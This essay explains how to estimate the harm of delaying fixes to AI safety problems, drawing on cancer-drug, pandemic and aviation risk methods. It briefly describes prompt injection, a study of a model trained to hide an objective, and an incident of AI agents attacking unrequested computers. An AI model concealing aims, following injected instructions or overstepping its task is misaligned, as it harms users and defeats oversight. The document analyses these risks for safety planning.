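# Estimating the cost of delay for unsolved AI safety problems

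## What a cost-of-delay estimate measures

Cost of delay, a term from product development, is the value an organisation loses per week or month because something useful arrives late. *Cost-of-Delay* (Goljan, Ritschel and colleagues, 2021) traces the idea to Donald Reinertsen, who found that a six-month delay can reduce a product's lifetime profit by a third. Managers use such figures to decide which job to do first and how much to pay for finishing sooner.

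In AI safety, the cost of delay is measured in harm instead of profit. An open safety problem is a known way AI systems can cause harm that has no adequate remedy in use, and its cost of delay is the extra expected harm per unit of time that the remedy is delayed. Goljan and colleagues made a similar change when they adapted the method for the US Air Force, which has no profits to lose. They kept two kinds of benefit, lower running costs and the avoidance of possible future costs. AI safety has problems of both kinds, since prompt injection mostly causes harm now and hidden misalignment may cause harm later.

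Prompt injection happens when an AI system reads material containing hidden instructions and follows them against its user's wishes. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, a 2025 article by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains that this is hard to stop because a language model predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far, with no built-in distinction between instructions and data. David C thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever fix this completely, in which case developers can only make attacks rarer and less damaging.

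Hidden misalignment means that an AI system has aims its developers did not intend and their tests fail to show. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a primer from the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that much of the evidence comes from staged experiments. In one, summarised in *AuditBench* (2026), Marks and colleagues trained a model to conceal an objective, and three of the four teams that looked for it succeeded. The main harm would come from later systems that are more capable than the people overseeing them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, who runs the AI developer Anthropic, describes an incident in which a swarm of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) attacked computers that nobody had asked them to attack. The incident hurt no one and did minimal economic damage, but Amodei thinks a more capable swarm, just as misaligned,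 could have caused a catastrophe.

### Two histories and one date

A cost-of-delay estimate compares two scenarios, one in which people start using a working remedy on date T and one in which they start using it a year later. The AI systems, their users and their attackers are the same in both. T may be long after somebody discovers the remedy.

The problem is eventually solved in both histories, which keeps the estimates low. Cotton-Barratt (2014), in *Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty*, worked out what a funder gains by paying for research now instead of a year from now. Cotton-Barratt reasons that if the funder waits, somebody will usually do the work later. The funder can therefore claim only the benefit during the gap, which is generally far less than the solution's total benefit.

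The formula follows from the comparison. Let h be the harm rate, meaning the harm per year that the problem does while it stays open, and let f be the fraction of that harm which the remedy removes. If the remedy arrives at T, then

total harm = (h summed from now until T) + (1 − f) × (h summed from T onwards).

Write the same line for T + 1 and subtract the first from the second. Everything before T cancels, because the problem was open in both histories. Everything after T + 1 cancels too, because both histories then have the remedy. What remains is

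**cost of a slip from T to T + 1 = f × (h summed from T to T + 1).**

For a very short slip, this becomes f times the harm rate at T. *Cost of Delay*, a guide from Black Swan Farming, a consultancy that teaches the method, gives the business equivalent as the partial derivative of total expected value with respect to time.

The cost of delay is easiest to estimate when harm occurs at a constant rate. Suppose that prompt injection does $100 million of harm every year and that a remedy would remove 80 percent of it. (These figures, like the others about AI harm below, are invented for the arithmetic.) A remedy that comes a year late then costs $80 million, whichever year it was due, and one that comes three months late costs $20 million. Businesses often calculate the cost of delay this way. Black Swan Farming put the cost of delay for one software feature at the shipping company Maersk Line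 at more than $200,000 a week. The feature spent 38 weeks waiting in queues, which cost nearly $8 million in total.

Two details of the business method carry over to safety. First, delaying a remedy loses a period of its full, peak benefit, even though remedies spread gradually. The delay postpones the slow start without removing it, as Black Swan Farming's *Four steps to Quantifying Cost of Delay* shows with a pair of curves. Second, the loss is smaller if a partial substitute already exists. Mitchell (2017), in *Value of time/Cost of delay in R&D*, estimates that a product with mature sales of £10 million a year and a 50 percent gross margin loses about £100,000 for each week of delay, but warns that the firm may be able to keep selling the old product in the meantime. Similarly, developers already use partial safeguards against prompt injection, so the harm rate in the formula should include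 only the harm that remains with those safeguards in place.

### Which year the slip costs

If a research programme loses a year now and its whole schedule moves back by a year, the cost of delay is the harm done in the year after the original solution date. This year's harm doesn't count, because the problem would have stayed open this year anyway. If the harm rate is constant, both years give the same estimate. If the rate changes, the estimates can differ greatly, and it is easy to use this year's harm by mistake.

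Suppose a problem does $100 million of harm in 2027 and twice as much each year after that, and a remedy removes 80 percent of the harm.

| Year | Harm if solved at the start of 2030 ($ million) | Harm if solved at the start of 2031 ($ million) | Difference ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| 2028 | 200 | 200 | 0 |
| 2029 | 400 | 400 | 0 |
| 2030 | 160 | 800 | 640 |
| 2031 | 320 | 320 | 0 |

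The delay costs $640 million. An estimate based on the harm in 2027 would have been $80 million, an eighth of the correct figure. The doubling is only an illustration, and AI use may grow at a different rate.

If a problem is declining, an estimate based on this year's harm will instead overstate the harm from a delay. SQL injection, for example, is an older attack in which a website's database treats a visitor's input as a command. It peaked around 2010, according to David C, and is now rare because developers moved to safer defaults.

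Goljan and colleagues describe the extreme case, a deadline, where the cost of delay stays at zero until the "last responsible moment" and then begins to rise. Hidden misalignment may be close to this. If dangerous systems are ten years away and the remedy is expected in five, a one-year delay does almost no harm. If the remedy is expected just as those systems arrive, the same delay may do more harm than every other open problem combined. The cost of delay therefore depends heavily on when the systems and the remedy arrive, and nobody knows either date well.

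### What goes into the estimate

The harm rate is usually too coarse to guess directly, and it helps to split it:

harm rate = exposure × frequency × severity.

Exposure is the amount of AI use in which the problem could cause harm, such as the number of tasks agents carry out in a year. Frequency is how often harm occurs per unit of exposure. Severity is the average loss per incident. If agents carry out 10 billion exposed tasks a year and prompt injection causes harm in one in a million of them, there are 10,000 incidents a year. At an average loss of $10,000, the harm rate is $100 million a year.

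Besides these three, the estimator needs the solution date, the fraction f of harm that the remedy removes, and a way to value the losses. If David C is right about prompt injection, no remedy will ever bring f to 1, and "solving" the problem means agreeing on a lower value that counts as good enough.

*Cost of Delay*, a short guide from the Project Management Institute, says that a team must decide how to measure value before it can estimate the cost of a delay. In their Air Force trial, Goljan and colleagues counted only the working hours that each piece of software would save, at official pay rates, and got figures between $24 and $1,140 a week. They warn that some benefits cannot be expressed in dollars. This difficulty arises sooner in AI safety estimates, because the losses may be stolen money in one case and deaths in another. Deaths can be counted as lives or as life-years (one life-year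 is one year of life for one person), but neither can be added to dollars until somebody sets an exchange rate.

Because the inputs are multiplied together, their errors multiply too. If exposure, frequency and severity are each three times too high, the harm rate is 27 times too high. Errors will often partly cancel, but they may not, especially when one person has guessed all three, because the same optimism or pessimism can skew every guess.

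### Expected values and hazards

Many of the inputs are probabilities. The expected cost is the size of each possible loss times its probability, summed over all possible outcomes. A 1% chance each year of losing $5 billion has an expected cost of $50 million a year, although the actual loss in any year is either nothing or $5 billion.

An uncertain solution date works the same way. For each year in which the solution might arrive, Cotton-Barratt weights the benefit of having it a little earlier by the probability of that year. In the doubling example, suppose the remedy is equally likely to come at the start of 2029 or 2031. A one-year slip then costs $320 million or $1,280 million, and the expected cost is $800 million. When harm is growing fast, the late dates account for most of the expected cost, so using only the middle date, 2030, would give $640 million, which is a fifth too low.

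Yearly averages are awkward for a catastrophe that can happen only once, so researchers usually use a hazard rate, which is the chance per unit of time that the catastrophe happens now, given that it has not happened yet. With a hazard rate of 0.01 a month, if the catastrophe has not happened by the start of June, the chance that it happens during June is about 1 percent.

Cumulative hazard is the hazard rate added up over a period. The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, gives the example of a hazard rate of 0.01 a month, which adds up to 0.12 over a year. A cumulative hazard H corresponds to a probability of 1 − e^(−H), or about 11 percent in this example. The probability is slightly below 12 percent because the event can happen in a later month only if it hasn't already happened.

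A cost of delay stated in percentage points therefore depends on an estimate of all the other dangers. Suppose a delay leaves a hazard of 0.01 a month in place for one more year, adding 0.12 to the cumulative hazard. If the total would otherwise have been 0.12, the probability of catastrophe rises from 11 to 21 percent. If it would have been 1.39, the probability rises from 75 to about 78 percent. The same delay adds ten percentage points in the first case and three in the second because catastrophe was already more likely in the second.

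### Delaying a solution and delaying AI

In public debate, "delay" more often means slowing AI development itself, a different change whose effect can have the opposite sign. A late solution changes T but not the harm rate. Slower AI development changes the harm rate, because the systems that would do the harm arrive later, but it may not change T if safety researchers carry on as before.

The doubling example shows how much the two differ. If the solution arrives at the start of 2030, the problem does $700 million of harm first. If AI use stays at its 2027 level for one extra year before growing again, and the solution date doesn't change, that harm falls to $400 million. If safety research also pauses for that year, the solution arrives at the start of 2031, after $800 million of harm. The increase of $100 million over the original $700 million is the harm from one more year at the 2027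 level, so this is an exception where the current year is the right one to use.

Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024) reaches a parallel result about progress in general, where the value of advancing it depends on whether humanity's end moves forward too. If the end has a fixed date, bringing all progress forward by a year replaces a year at today's quality of life with an extra year at the final quality of life. If the end also comes a year earlier, people lose a year and gain nothing in return.

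The case for slowing AI is that safety work would continue during the delay. Amodei believes that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if developers spent it on alignment. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) gives the condition for this to work, which is that the safety knowledge gained in an extra month must outweigh the danger of another month with the systems already in use. Without that learning, delay only adds exposure to the danger. It is hard to say whether the condition holds because, as Gan admits, nobody has measured how much hazard a month of safety research removes.

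Delaying AI also has a cost that delaying a safety solution does not. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) points out that about 170,000 people die every day, many of them from diseases that a safe and very capable AI might cure. Those deaths belong in an estimate of the cost of delaying AI, but not in an estimate for prompt injection, because the two histories it compares contain the same AI systems.

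Delaying a training run can postpone dangerous AI capabilities by much less than the length of the delay. In November 2026, Anthropic put off the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks while its other research continued. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled the effect and found that dangerous capabilities would arrive a median of two or three days later, though the group thinks its model somewhat understates the delay.

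## How health economists count the harm of a late treatment

When a cancer drug that works reaches patients a year late, some of them die sooner than they would have with it. Health researchers estimate the loss by multiplying three numbers:

**life-years lost = eligible patients per year × survival gain per patient × years of delay.**

The number of patients per year multiplied by the survival gain per patient is the medical version of f × h, the harm a remedy would remove each year. Multiplying this harm by the years of delay assumes that it stays constant, which is reasonable for a common cancer over a year or two.

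*The importance of greater speed in drug development for advanced malignancies* (Stewart, Stewart and colleagues, 2018) applied the method to 21 therapies for advanced cancer, in 27 combinations of drug and cancer. It took the survival gain from each drug's phase III trial (the large, late trial that compares a drug with existing treatment) and used annual deaths from the cancer as the number of eligible patients. For example, nivolumab extended median survival in one type of lung cancer by 0.27 years, or about three months. That cancer kills 44,941 people a year in North America, so each year of delay loses 44,941 × 0.27 = 12,134 life-years.

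Adding up all the drugs gives 240,085 life-years lost per year of delay in North America and 2,541,274 worldwide. David Stewart, an oncologist at the University of Ottawa, presented an earlier version of the estimate in 2015. The ASCO Post's *Impact of Time to Drug Approval on Potential Years of Life Lost* gives his figures as 29 life-years per hour in North America and 260 worldwide. Over the 8,760 hours in a year, that is about 254,000 and 2.3 million life-years, close to the later totals. Converting units can also catch mistakes. CancerNetwork quoted the talk as 29 life-years per day, "one for every 2 minutes", but one every two minutes is 30 an hour, so the figure should be per hour.

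### What the totals assume

The biggest assumption, which Stewart and colleagues state openly, is that every relevant patient would take the drug. In practice, some patients are too ill, some decline, and some live where nobody will pay for it. In Ontario, only 24 percent of patients with metastatic non-small-cell lung cancer receive approved, government-funded drug therapies. If the same share of North American patients took nivolumab, a year's delay would mean about 2,900 lost life-years instead of 12,134. Stewart and colleagues reply that the loss would be substantial even if few patients got the drugs. They are right, but a fourfold error matters when comparing the loss with the cost of shortening the delay.

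They also assume that drugs work as well in ordinary hospitals as in trials, although the evidence they cite on this is mixed.

The totals count some patients more than once. Four of the therapies are for prostate cancer, and Stewart and colleagues apply each one's survival gain to all 33,480 North American men who die of the disease in a year. The four gains total 1.34 years per man. Some men may take several of these drugs in turn, but trials of single drugs can't show whether the gains add up. Counting only the largest gain would cut the prostate figure from about 44,900 life-years to 13,400. It would be easy to make the same mistake by adding together the benefits of two AI safeguards that block the same attacks.

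Stewart and colleagues also estimate the loss between a drug's discovery and its approval by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The median time is 12 years, and the loss across all the drugs is 31.5 million life-years worldwide. I would trust this less than the yearly figure, because it is based on comparing what happened with a history in which patients got each drug the day it was discovered. Researchers spent much of the 12 years finding out whether the drug worked. The FDA's review took a small part of that time, and for 18 of the 27 combinations the agency granted approval before the phase III results appeared in a journal. Stewart and colleagues still think much of the testing time is avoidable, since starting a trial can take hundreds of steps, many of which add little.

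### Counting from the day of proof

*Potential Life‐Years Lost* (Gotfrit, Shin and colleagues, 2020) measured the delay from a later point, the day researchers published or presented the trial showing that a drug worked, to the day the first Canadian province agreed to pay for it. It covered 21 drugs for advanced lung, breast and colorectal cancer that went through Canada's national funding assessment between 2011 and 2016. The median wait was 26.6 months, and the longest part, typically about a year, passed before the manufacturer applied for the assessment. Patients lost 39,067 life-years in total, 32,376 in lung cancer and 6,691 in breast cancer.

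Colorectal cancer adds nothing to that total. Three colorectal drugs extended life in trials, but no province had agreed to fund them by the end of the study, so their delays had no end date and Gotfrit and colleagues left them out. When the researchers counted only the delay up to the end of the national assessment, the same drugs accounted for 17,345 life-years. The method multiplies by the length of the delay, so it needs an end date, which an unsolved AI safety problem doesn't yet have.

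Gotfrit and colleagues note that their total understates the harm in other provinces, which took up to two years longer than the first one to start paying for the drugs. It also overstates the harm where patients got the drugs early through private insurance or special programmes, or where the drugs had close substitutes.

The baseline for measuring delay can matter more than any of this. *Impact of Systemic Delays for Patient Access to Oncology Drugs* (Sehdev, Gotfrit and colleagues, 2024) describes another Canadian study, by Vanderpuye-Orgle and colleagues, which found a loss of at most 1,740 life-years for three lung cancer drugs, about a nineteenth of Gotfrit and colleagues' lung figure. Part of the gap is due to the smaller number of drugs. But Vanderpuye-Orgle and colleagues also seem to have counted only the time beyond some normal review period, because their delays at the national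 regulator were between 5 and 94 days, while Canadian reviews took a median of 216 days.

*Life-Years Lost Due to Regulatory and Reimbursement Delays*, by Civitelli, Therianos and colleagues, covers prostate, breast and lung cancer drugs that England, Scotland and France began to fund in 2022–2024. It includes seven cases from England and eight from each of the other two countries, and divides the delay into two stages. The results, from a 2025 conference, are preliminary.

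| | England | Scotland | France |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average days from published proof to marketing authorisation | 237 | 275 | 338 |
| Life-years lost in that time | 25,062 | 1,787 | 43,845 |
| Average days from authorisation to funding decision | 537 | 650 | 33 |
| Life-years lost in that time | 21,471 | 4,630 | 16,682 |

France lost about 130 life-years per day of average delay before authorisation and about 500 per day after it, even though the drugs and patients were the same. This is probably because a drug with many patients, or a large benefit, waited much longer after authorisation than the average 33 days, though Civitelli and colleagues give no figures by drug. An estimator should therefore do the multiplication for each drug and then add up the results, because multiplying the averages can give a very different answer.

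### Drugs that turn out not to work

All of these researchers chose drugs that had already succeeded. Someone estimating the harm of a delay in advance does not know which remedies will succeed, and the US accelerated approval programme gives some idea of how much difference this makes. Under this programme, the FDA approves drugs based on early signs, such as shrinking tumours, before anyone knows whether they help patients live longer. The manufacturer is supposed to find that out afterwards.

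Naci, Shahzad and colleagues (2025), in *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs*, estimated what patients gained from getting drugs early in this way. They studied 90 uses of cancer drugs that the FDA approved between 2012 and 2020. They used insurance claims to estimate how many people on Medicare, the US public insurance for those aged 65 and over, had started each drug during the early period, rather than assuming that everyone eligible took it. They then applied survival results from trials, including trials that finished years later.

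About 178,708 people got early access, and they gained 76,164 life-years by the end of 2022. Three of the 90 approvals produced 68.4 percent of the gain. Only 45.3 percent of patients received a drug for a use in which trials showed it extended life. Forty-one uses produced no gain, and four shortened patients' lives.

Patients gained an average of 0.43 years each. If the whole gain went to patients whose drugs had a proven survival benefit, which is roughly right, those patients gained about 0.94 years each. An analyst who assumed that every drug would work as well as those with a proven benefit would have predicted a gain of about 168,000 life-years, more than twice the actual figure.

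Delaying a remedy that might not work has a lower expected cost than delaying one that does. In the invented prompt injection example, a year's delay cost $80 million. If the remedy has a 30 percent chance of working and otherwise does nothing, the expected cost is $24 million. Even a correct success rate may not give a good estimate, because a few treatments can produce most of the gains. Without its three best approvals, the US programme would have gained about 24,000 life-years instead of 76,000, and it would have been hard to identify those three beforehand.

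An industry-sponsored study gave a much higher total for accelerated approval. Johnson & Johnson's *Life years gained from the FDA accelerated approval program in oncology* estimates that 69 treatments approved between 2006 and 2022 added 263,000 life-years. Naci and colleagues fairly object that the study left out 47 percent of the eligible uses and relied partly on trials without random assignment, but these flaws may not explain the gap. The industry total covers 911,000 patients, according to ICER's *Strengthening the FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway* (2026), a white paper from a US institute that assesses the value of drugs. That is 0.29 years per patient, less than Naci and colleagues found. The totals differ mainly because the industry study covered more patients over more years.

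### When it pays to wait

Adopting a remedy too early also does harm. Naci and colleagues estimate that early access cost Medicare an extra $20.1 billion, including $11.9 billion for uses with no survival benefit. They didn't count the side effects of drugs that did not work.

*Expected value of information and decision making in HTA* (Eckermann and Willan, 2007) sets out three options for a health service facing a promising but uncertain treatment. It can adopt the treatment without further evidence, adopt it and run a trial at the same time, or wait until a trial is done. Waiting deprives patients of a treatment that is probably good, but the health service learns from the trial whether to use it at all.

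Suppose 10,000 patients a year could take a new drug over the next ten years. The drug has a 60 percent chance of adding 0.3 years to each patient's life and a 40 percent chance of taking away 0.2 years through side effects. The expected gain is 0.6 × 0.3 − 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.1 years per patient, so adopting the drug and never testing it gains 100,000 × 0.1 = 10,000 life-years. Now suppose a two-year trial would show whether the drug works. If everybody waits for the result, 80,000 patients remain, and they get the drug only if it works. The expected gain is then 0.6 × 80,000 × 0.3 = 14,400 life-years.

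| Choice | Expected life-years gained |
|---|---|
| Adopt now, no trial | 10,000 |
| Wait two years for the trial | 14,400 |
| Adopt now, run the trial, withdraw the drug at once if it fails | 16,400 |
| The same, but withdrawal takes three more years | 14,000 |

Waiting for the trial is expected to save 4,400 more life-years than adopting the drug untested, because the trial prevents an expected 6,400 life-years of harm while the delay forgoes 2,000 life-years of benefit from treatment. The example ignores the price of the trial. An analyst who assumed that the drug works would have estimated that the same two-year wait loses 2 × 10,000 × 0.3 = 6,000 life-years, and so would have counted waiting as a net loss.

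Economists call this kind of benefit the *option value of delay*. *The option value of delay in health technology assessment* (2008) shows that if a decision can't be reversed, waiting for a trial is better than adopting without one when the expected value of the trial's information exceeds its expected cost, including the cost of leaving patients untreated. If the health service can reverse its decision, adopting the treatment while running the trial may be best, but this option loses value as reversal gets more expensive. Reversal can also be slow. In Naci and colleagues' data, breast cancer uses without a survival benefit stayed in the early period for an average of 36.4 months before the FDA confirmed or withdrew them, compared with 16.3 months for those with a benefit.

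The length of the trial also matters. If the trial in the example took five years, waiting would gain only 9,000 life-years, and adopting the drug untested would be better. Eckermann and Willan make the same point in a later paper, where they note that the time spent recruiting and following patients reduces the number who can benefit from the trial's results.

A decision-maker can also revisit the choice as evidence comes in. *Population-level intervention and information collection in dynamic healthcare policy* describes a model by McCardle with two thresholds for the expected benefit. It is best to adopt above the upper threshold, reject below the lower one, and keep gathering information in between. The thresholds move closer together as uncertainty falls.

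Whether a delay is worth the harm it causes therefore depends on what people learn during it. Canadian patients typically waited a year for a manufacturer to apply after the trial had shown that the drug worked, so doctors probably learned little during that year. Stewart and colleagues' larger totals include years of testing, but without that testing nobody would have known which drugs to include.

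### A pandemic that has not happened

Unlike cancer researchers, who can count current deaths, pandemic planners have to estimate the harm from diseases that don't exist yet. The 100 Days Mission, a plan endorsed by the G7 and G20, aims to have vaccines ready within 100 days of a dangerous new pathogen emerging. In *Health and economic impacts of Lassa vaccination campaigns in West Africa*, Smith, Turner and colleagues (2024) estimated what this would achieve against "Lassa-X", a hypothetical variant of the Lassa virus that spreads more easily and makes people sicker.

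In one model, Lassa-X kills 25,000 people in West Africa within about two years and causes the loss of 1.2 million disability-adjusted life-years (DALYs), a measure that adds years lived in poor health to years lost through death. Vaccination starts 100 days after the disease is discovered, with a vaccine that is 70 percent effective against both infection and illness. If health services can vaccinate 40 percent of the population a year, they prevent 74 percent of the loss. At 2.5 percent a year they prevent only 11 percent, so a remedy that arrives on time may still do little good if people adopt it slowly. The type of vaccine matters about as much. Even at the 40 percent rate, a vaccine that prevents illness but not infection prevents only 22 percent of the loss.

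These figures apply only if Lassa-X emerges. Estimating the harm from each year of delay therefore requires multiplying them by the yearly chance that it does, a step the cancer studies don't need. If that chance were 1 percent, a number chosen only for illustration, each year without the ability to vaccinate from day 100 would add about 8,900 DALYs on average with the fastest rollout and 1,300 with the slowest. At 0.1 percent, the harm would be a tenth as large.

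*Pandemic preparedness and response*, a survey of experts about the 100 Days Mission, cites risk modellers' estimate that the chance of a pandemic as bad as COVID-19 in the next ten years is 27.5 percent, or 8.1 percent if vaccines are available within 100 days. Assuming constant hazard rates, these correspond to about 0.032 and 0.008 a year. If the ability to make vaccines this quickly comes a year late, one of the ten years has the higher rate, and the ten-year chance rises from 8.1 to about 10.3 percent. A year's delay therefore adds about two percentage points of risk, a figure that does not include a value for the lives lost.

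A stockpiled substitute reduces the harm of a late vaccine. *Quantifying the impact of a broadly protective sarbecovirus vaccine* (Whittaker, Barnsley and colleagues, 2025) models "SARS-X", an imaginary relative of the virus behind COVID-19. In the model, if a vaccine made for SARS-X takes 250 days and governments impose no restrictions, 8.6 people in every 1,000 die. A weaker vaccine against the whole family of viruses, ready in advance for people over 60, reduces this to 3.85.

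### From medicine to AI

The same arithmetic works for prompt injection. The number of incidents per year (exposure times frequency) replaces the number of eligible patients, and the average loss that a remedy would prevent replaces the survival gain.

The health data are much harder to replace in AI safety. Cancer researchers can look up how many people die of a disease, but any count of prompt injections will be incomplete because victims may never learn of them. Drug trials also measure a survival gain that should hold fairly well for next year's patients. Developers can test a defence against known prompt injections, but the result may soon be out of date because attackers will change their methods once the defence is in use. However, developers can often switch off a bad defence quickly, which favours adopting a defence while still testing it.

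Hidden misalignment is more like the pandemic case, since most of the harm would come from systems that don't exist yet. Smith and colleagues could build on what is known about the real Lassa virus, and Whittaker and colleagues on two real coronaviruses, but nobody has comparable data on a catastrophe caused by a misaligned AI system. Waiting for a trial may also be less useful here. In the drug example, the two-year wait was worthwhile because the trial was certain to reveal a bad drug. A treatment for hidden misalignment might only teach a system to hide its aims better, and testers could easily mistake that for success.

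## How aviation regulators estimate the harm from a known defect before it is fixed

Most of the cancer researchers measured delays that had already happened, but the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has to estimate harm in advance, while passengers are still flying in an aircraft with a known defect and the fix isn't ready. It uses the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology (TARAM) to predict how many people the defect will kill if it is never fixed, and how many it will kill before the fix arrives. A review board uses these figures to decide whether to issue an airworthiness directive, which legally requires airlines to correct the defect, and how long to give them.

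The formulas below come from a draft revision of the FAA's *Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology (TARAM) Handbook*. The FAA opened the draft for public comment in March 2025, according to *FAA Publishes Risk Assessment Guidance for Public Comment* (2025), a notice from MARPA, a trade association for makers of aircraft parts. The accompanying policy statement, the FAA's *Risk Assessment Methodology for Transport Category Airplanes*, has "DRAFT" in place of a date. The FAA does not appear to have adopted either document, so the 2011 edition probably still applies. The formulas in both editions multiply the same basic factors.

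### The formula

If a fault is equally likely to occur at any age of the aircraft, the expected number of deaths is

**deaths = F × U × Σ × T × CP × FIR × EO.**

The values on the right of the table are invented.

| Factor | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| F, frequency | Faults per flight hour | 2 per million |
| U, utilization | Hours each aircraft flies per day | 8 |
| Σ, number of aircraft | Aircraft that have the defect | 500 |
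| T, time | Days | 1 |
| CP, conditional probability | Chance that a fault leads to an unsafe outcome, here a crash | 0.005 |
| FIR, fatal injury ratio | Deaths per person aboard when that outcome happens | 0.75 |
| EO, exposed occupants | People aboard | 160 |

The fleet flies 500 × 8 = 4,000 hours a day, so it averages 0.008 faults and 0.00004 crashes a day. A crash kills an average of 0.75 × 160 = 120 people, which makes 0.0048 deaths a day, or about 1.75 a year. The harm rate for an AI problem is also the product of exposure, frequency and severity, but here each factor is split further.

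Some of the factors are easy to find. Airlines know how many hours they fly, and the fatal injury ratio can be calculated from past accidents. This ratio can exceed 1 because it includes people killed on the ground. The frequency is usually the number of faults divided by the hours flown so far. If the fault has never occurred, the FAA suggests using 0.693 divided by the hours flown, which is the rate that would have given an even chance of seeing no faults yet. If a design flaw is present in every aircraft, the analyst instead uses the frequency of the event that triggers it.

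The conditional probability is the hardest number to estimate. In the handbook's example, capacitors in a passenger entertainment unit have short-circuited nine times, and one of them burned through its case. The engineer takes the first fraction, 1/9, from those counts, but assumes that one burn-through in 20 starts a fire the crew can't control and that nine in ten such fires bring the aircraft down. Multiplying 1/9 × 1/20 × 9/10 gives a probability of 0.005 that a short circuit leads to a crash.

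Metal fatigue needs a different calculation because it becomes more likely as an aircraft ages. The analyst forecasts how many aircraft will develop a dangerous crack and multiplies that number by the chance that nobody notices the crack in time. For aluminium structures, the handbook's standard assumption is that the hazard rate rises with the cube of age. An aircraft twice as old is then eight times as likely to fail on its next flight, so a month's delay does more harm the later it comes.

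### How long airlines may wait

TARAM applies the formula to several periods. The results below assume that the example fleet will fly for another 30 years, that engineers need a year to design the fix, and that airlines then have a year to install it.

| Measure | Period | Deaths in the example | Guideline in the draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total uncorrected fleet risk | Remaining life of the fleet | 53 | 3 |
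| 90-day fleet risk | Next 90 days | 0.43 | None |
| Control program fleet risk | From the board's decision until the fix is installed | 2.6 | 3 |

A total uncorrected risk above 3 suggests that the FAA should order a fix. The 90-day figure helps it decide which defects to deal with first. The control program consists of designing, ordering and installing the fix. Its length here is 18 months because the average aircraft gets the fix halfway through the installation year.

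The time allowed for the whole programme is the number of days until expected deaths reach 3. At 0.0048 deaths a day, that is 3 ÷ 0.0048 = 625 days. If the fleet is growing, the analyst has to repeat the calculation using the average fleet size over that time. Suppose airlines add two aircraft every five days. Over 625 days the fleet would average 625 aircraft instead of 500, which cuts the time to 500 days. Over 500 days it would average only 600, which raises the time to 521 days. After a few more rounds the answer settles at 518 days.

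For aircraft carrying fewer than 150 people, the FAA leaves out the number aboard and counts "weighted events", so a crash that kills everyone counts as 1 however small the aircraft. The limit is then 0.02. The handbook's entertainment-unit example uses this version but wrongly gives an answer of 400 days. Its inputs give about 4,800 days, or longer once the fleet starts to shrink.

In the example, a limit of three expected deaths means accepting a 2.5 percent chance of a crash that kills 120 people. The FAA calls the limit a maximum and wants defects corrected "as soon as reasonably practical", but the calculation doesn't weigh the deaths against the cost of a faster fix. If the example's fix comes six months late, expected deaths rise by about 0.9, from 2.6 to 3.5, which exceeds the limit. A slip from 12 to 18 months would add just as many deaths but stay within the limit. Someone estimating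 the harm from delay should therefore use the deaths per day, since the time allowed only shows when a fixed allowance runs out.

The FAA has separate limits for the risk to individual passengers, because a very dangerous defect in a small fleet may cause few expected deaths in total. A risk of death above 1 in 10 million per flight hour suggests that the defect needs correcting. Above 1 in a million, the FAA considers urgent action, and above 1 in 100,000, the aircraft should not carry passengers.

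### The 737 MAX estimate

On 29 October 2018, a Boeing 737 MAX operated by Lion Air crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people aboard. A faulty sensor had indicated that the nose was too high, so the flight-control software MCAS repeatedly pushed it down. On 7 November, the FAA ordered airlines to make sure pilots knew how to recover. The order did not mention MCAS, according to FlightGlobal.

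The FAA finished a TARAM analysis on 3 December. The House Transportation Committee made it public a year later and describes it in detail in its final report on the MAX. Even with the November order in place, the FAA expected more than 15 fatal crashes over the life of a fleet of 4,800 aircraft if nobody fixed the software. Marco News' *FAA had predicted Boeing 737 Max would have 15 more fatal crashes* (2019) gives the figure as 15.4, and Gizmodo quotes the line "total uncorrected fatalities: 2920.9". That is about 190 deaths per crash, including five people on the ground for every 100 aboard. The committee puts the life of the fleet at 30 years, while Marco News says about 45.

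For its estimate, the FAA assumed that 99 crews in 100 would respond correctly within 10 seconds if MCAS activated wrongly, according to AINonline's *FAA Projected MCAS Could Cause 15 More Max Crashes* (2019). The House committee thinks this was far too optimistic, and points out that one of Boeing's test pilots had reacted too slowly in a simulator.

The review board considered the analysis on 11 December, and the FAA let the MAX keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software. The FAA expected the fix by July 2019. Boeing aimed to finish the redesign by 12 April, according to Insurance Journal (2020). Meanwhile, Boeing delivered nearly 150 more aircraft, bringing the fleet to 387. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed after MCAS again pushed the nose down, killing 157 people. The FAA grounded the MAX three days later.

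Steve Dickson, who became head of the FAA in 2019, defended the decision at a hearing that December. According to Aerospace America, he argued that the agency had believed the November order was enough for the time being. Boeing told FlightGlobal that its own TARAM analysis matched the FAA's and that the schedule for the fix followed the established process.

### How likely the second crash was

The widely reported figure of 15 crashes is for the case where the software is never fixed. It was a good reason to order a fix, which the FAA already intended to do, but the decision to keep flying depended on how many people would die in the few months before the fix arrived.

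The estimate of 15.4 crashes assumed a fleet of 4,800 aircraft, but an average of about 330 were flying during the 97 days between the estimate and the Ethiopian crash. If risk is proportional to the number of aircraft, the chance of a crash in those 97 days was between 0.6 percent, if the fleet lasts 45 years, and 0.9 percent, if it lasts 30. Spreading the crashes evenly over the fleet's life gives a much higher chance because it ignores how small the early fleet was. Over 30 years, an even spread means about one crash every two years and a chance of about 13 percent for the 97 days, or 9 percent if the fleet lasts 45 years. For all 132 days between the two crashes, it gives about 17 percent, or 12 percent with the longer fleet life.

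The FAA's plan could look acceptable under the same scaling. If deliveries had continued at the same pace until the start of July, the estimate implied about a 2 percent chance of a crash, or three to five expected deaths, which is at or slightly above the guideline of 3. The draft handbook sets a tighter limit of 1 death for the initial response when the aim is to prevent a second catastrophic accident. If that limit had applied to the software fix, expected deaths would have reached it after 58 to 84 days, before the Ethiopian crash.

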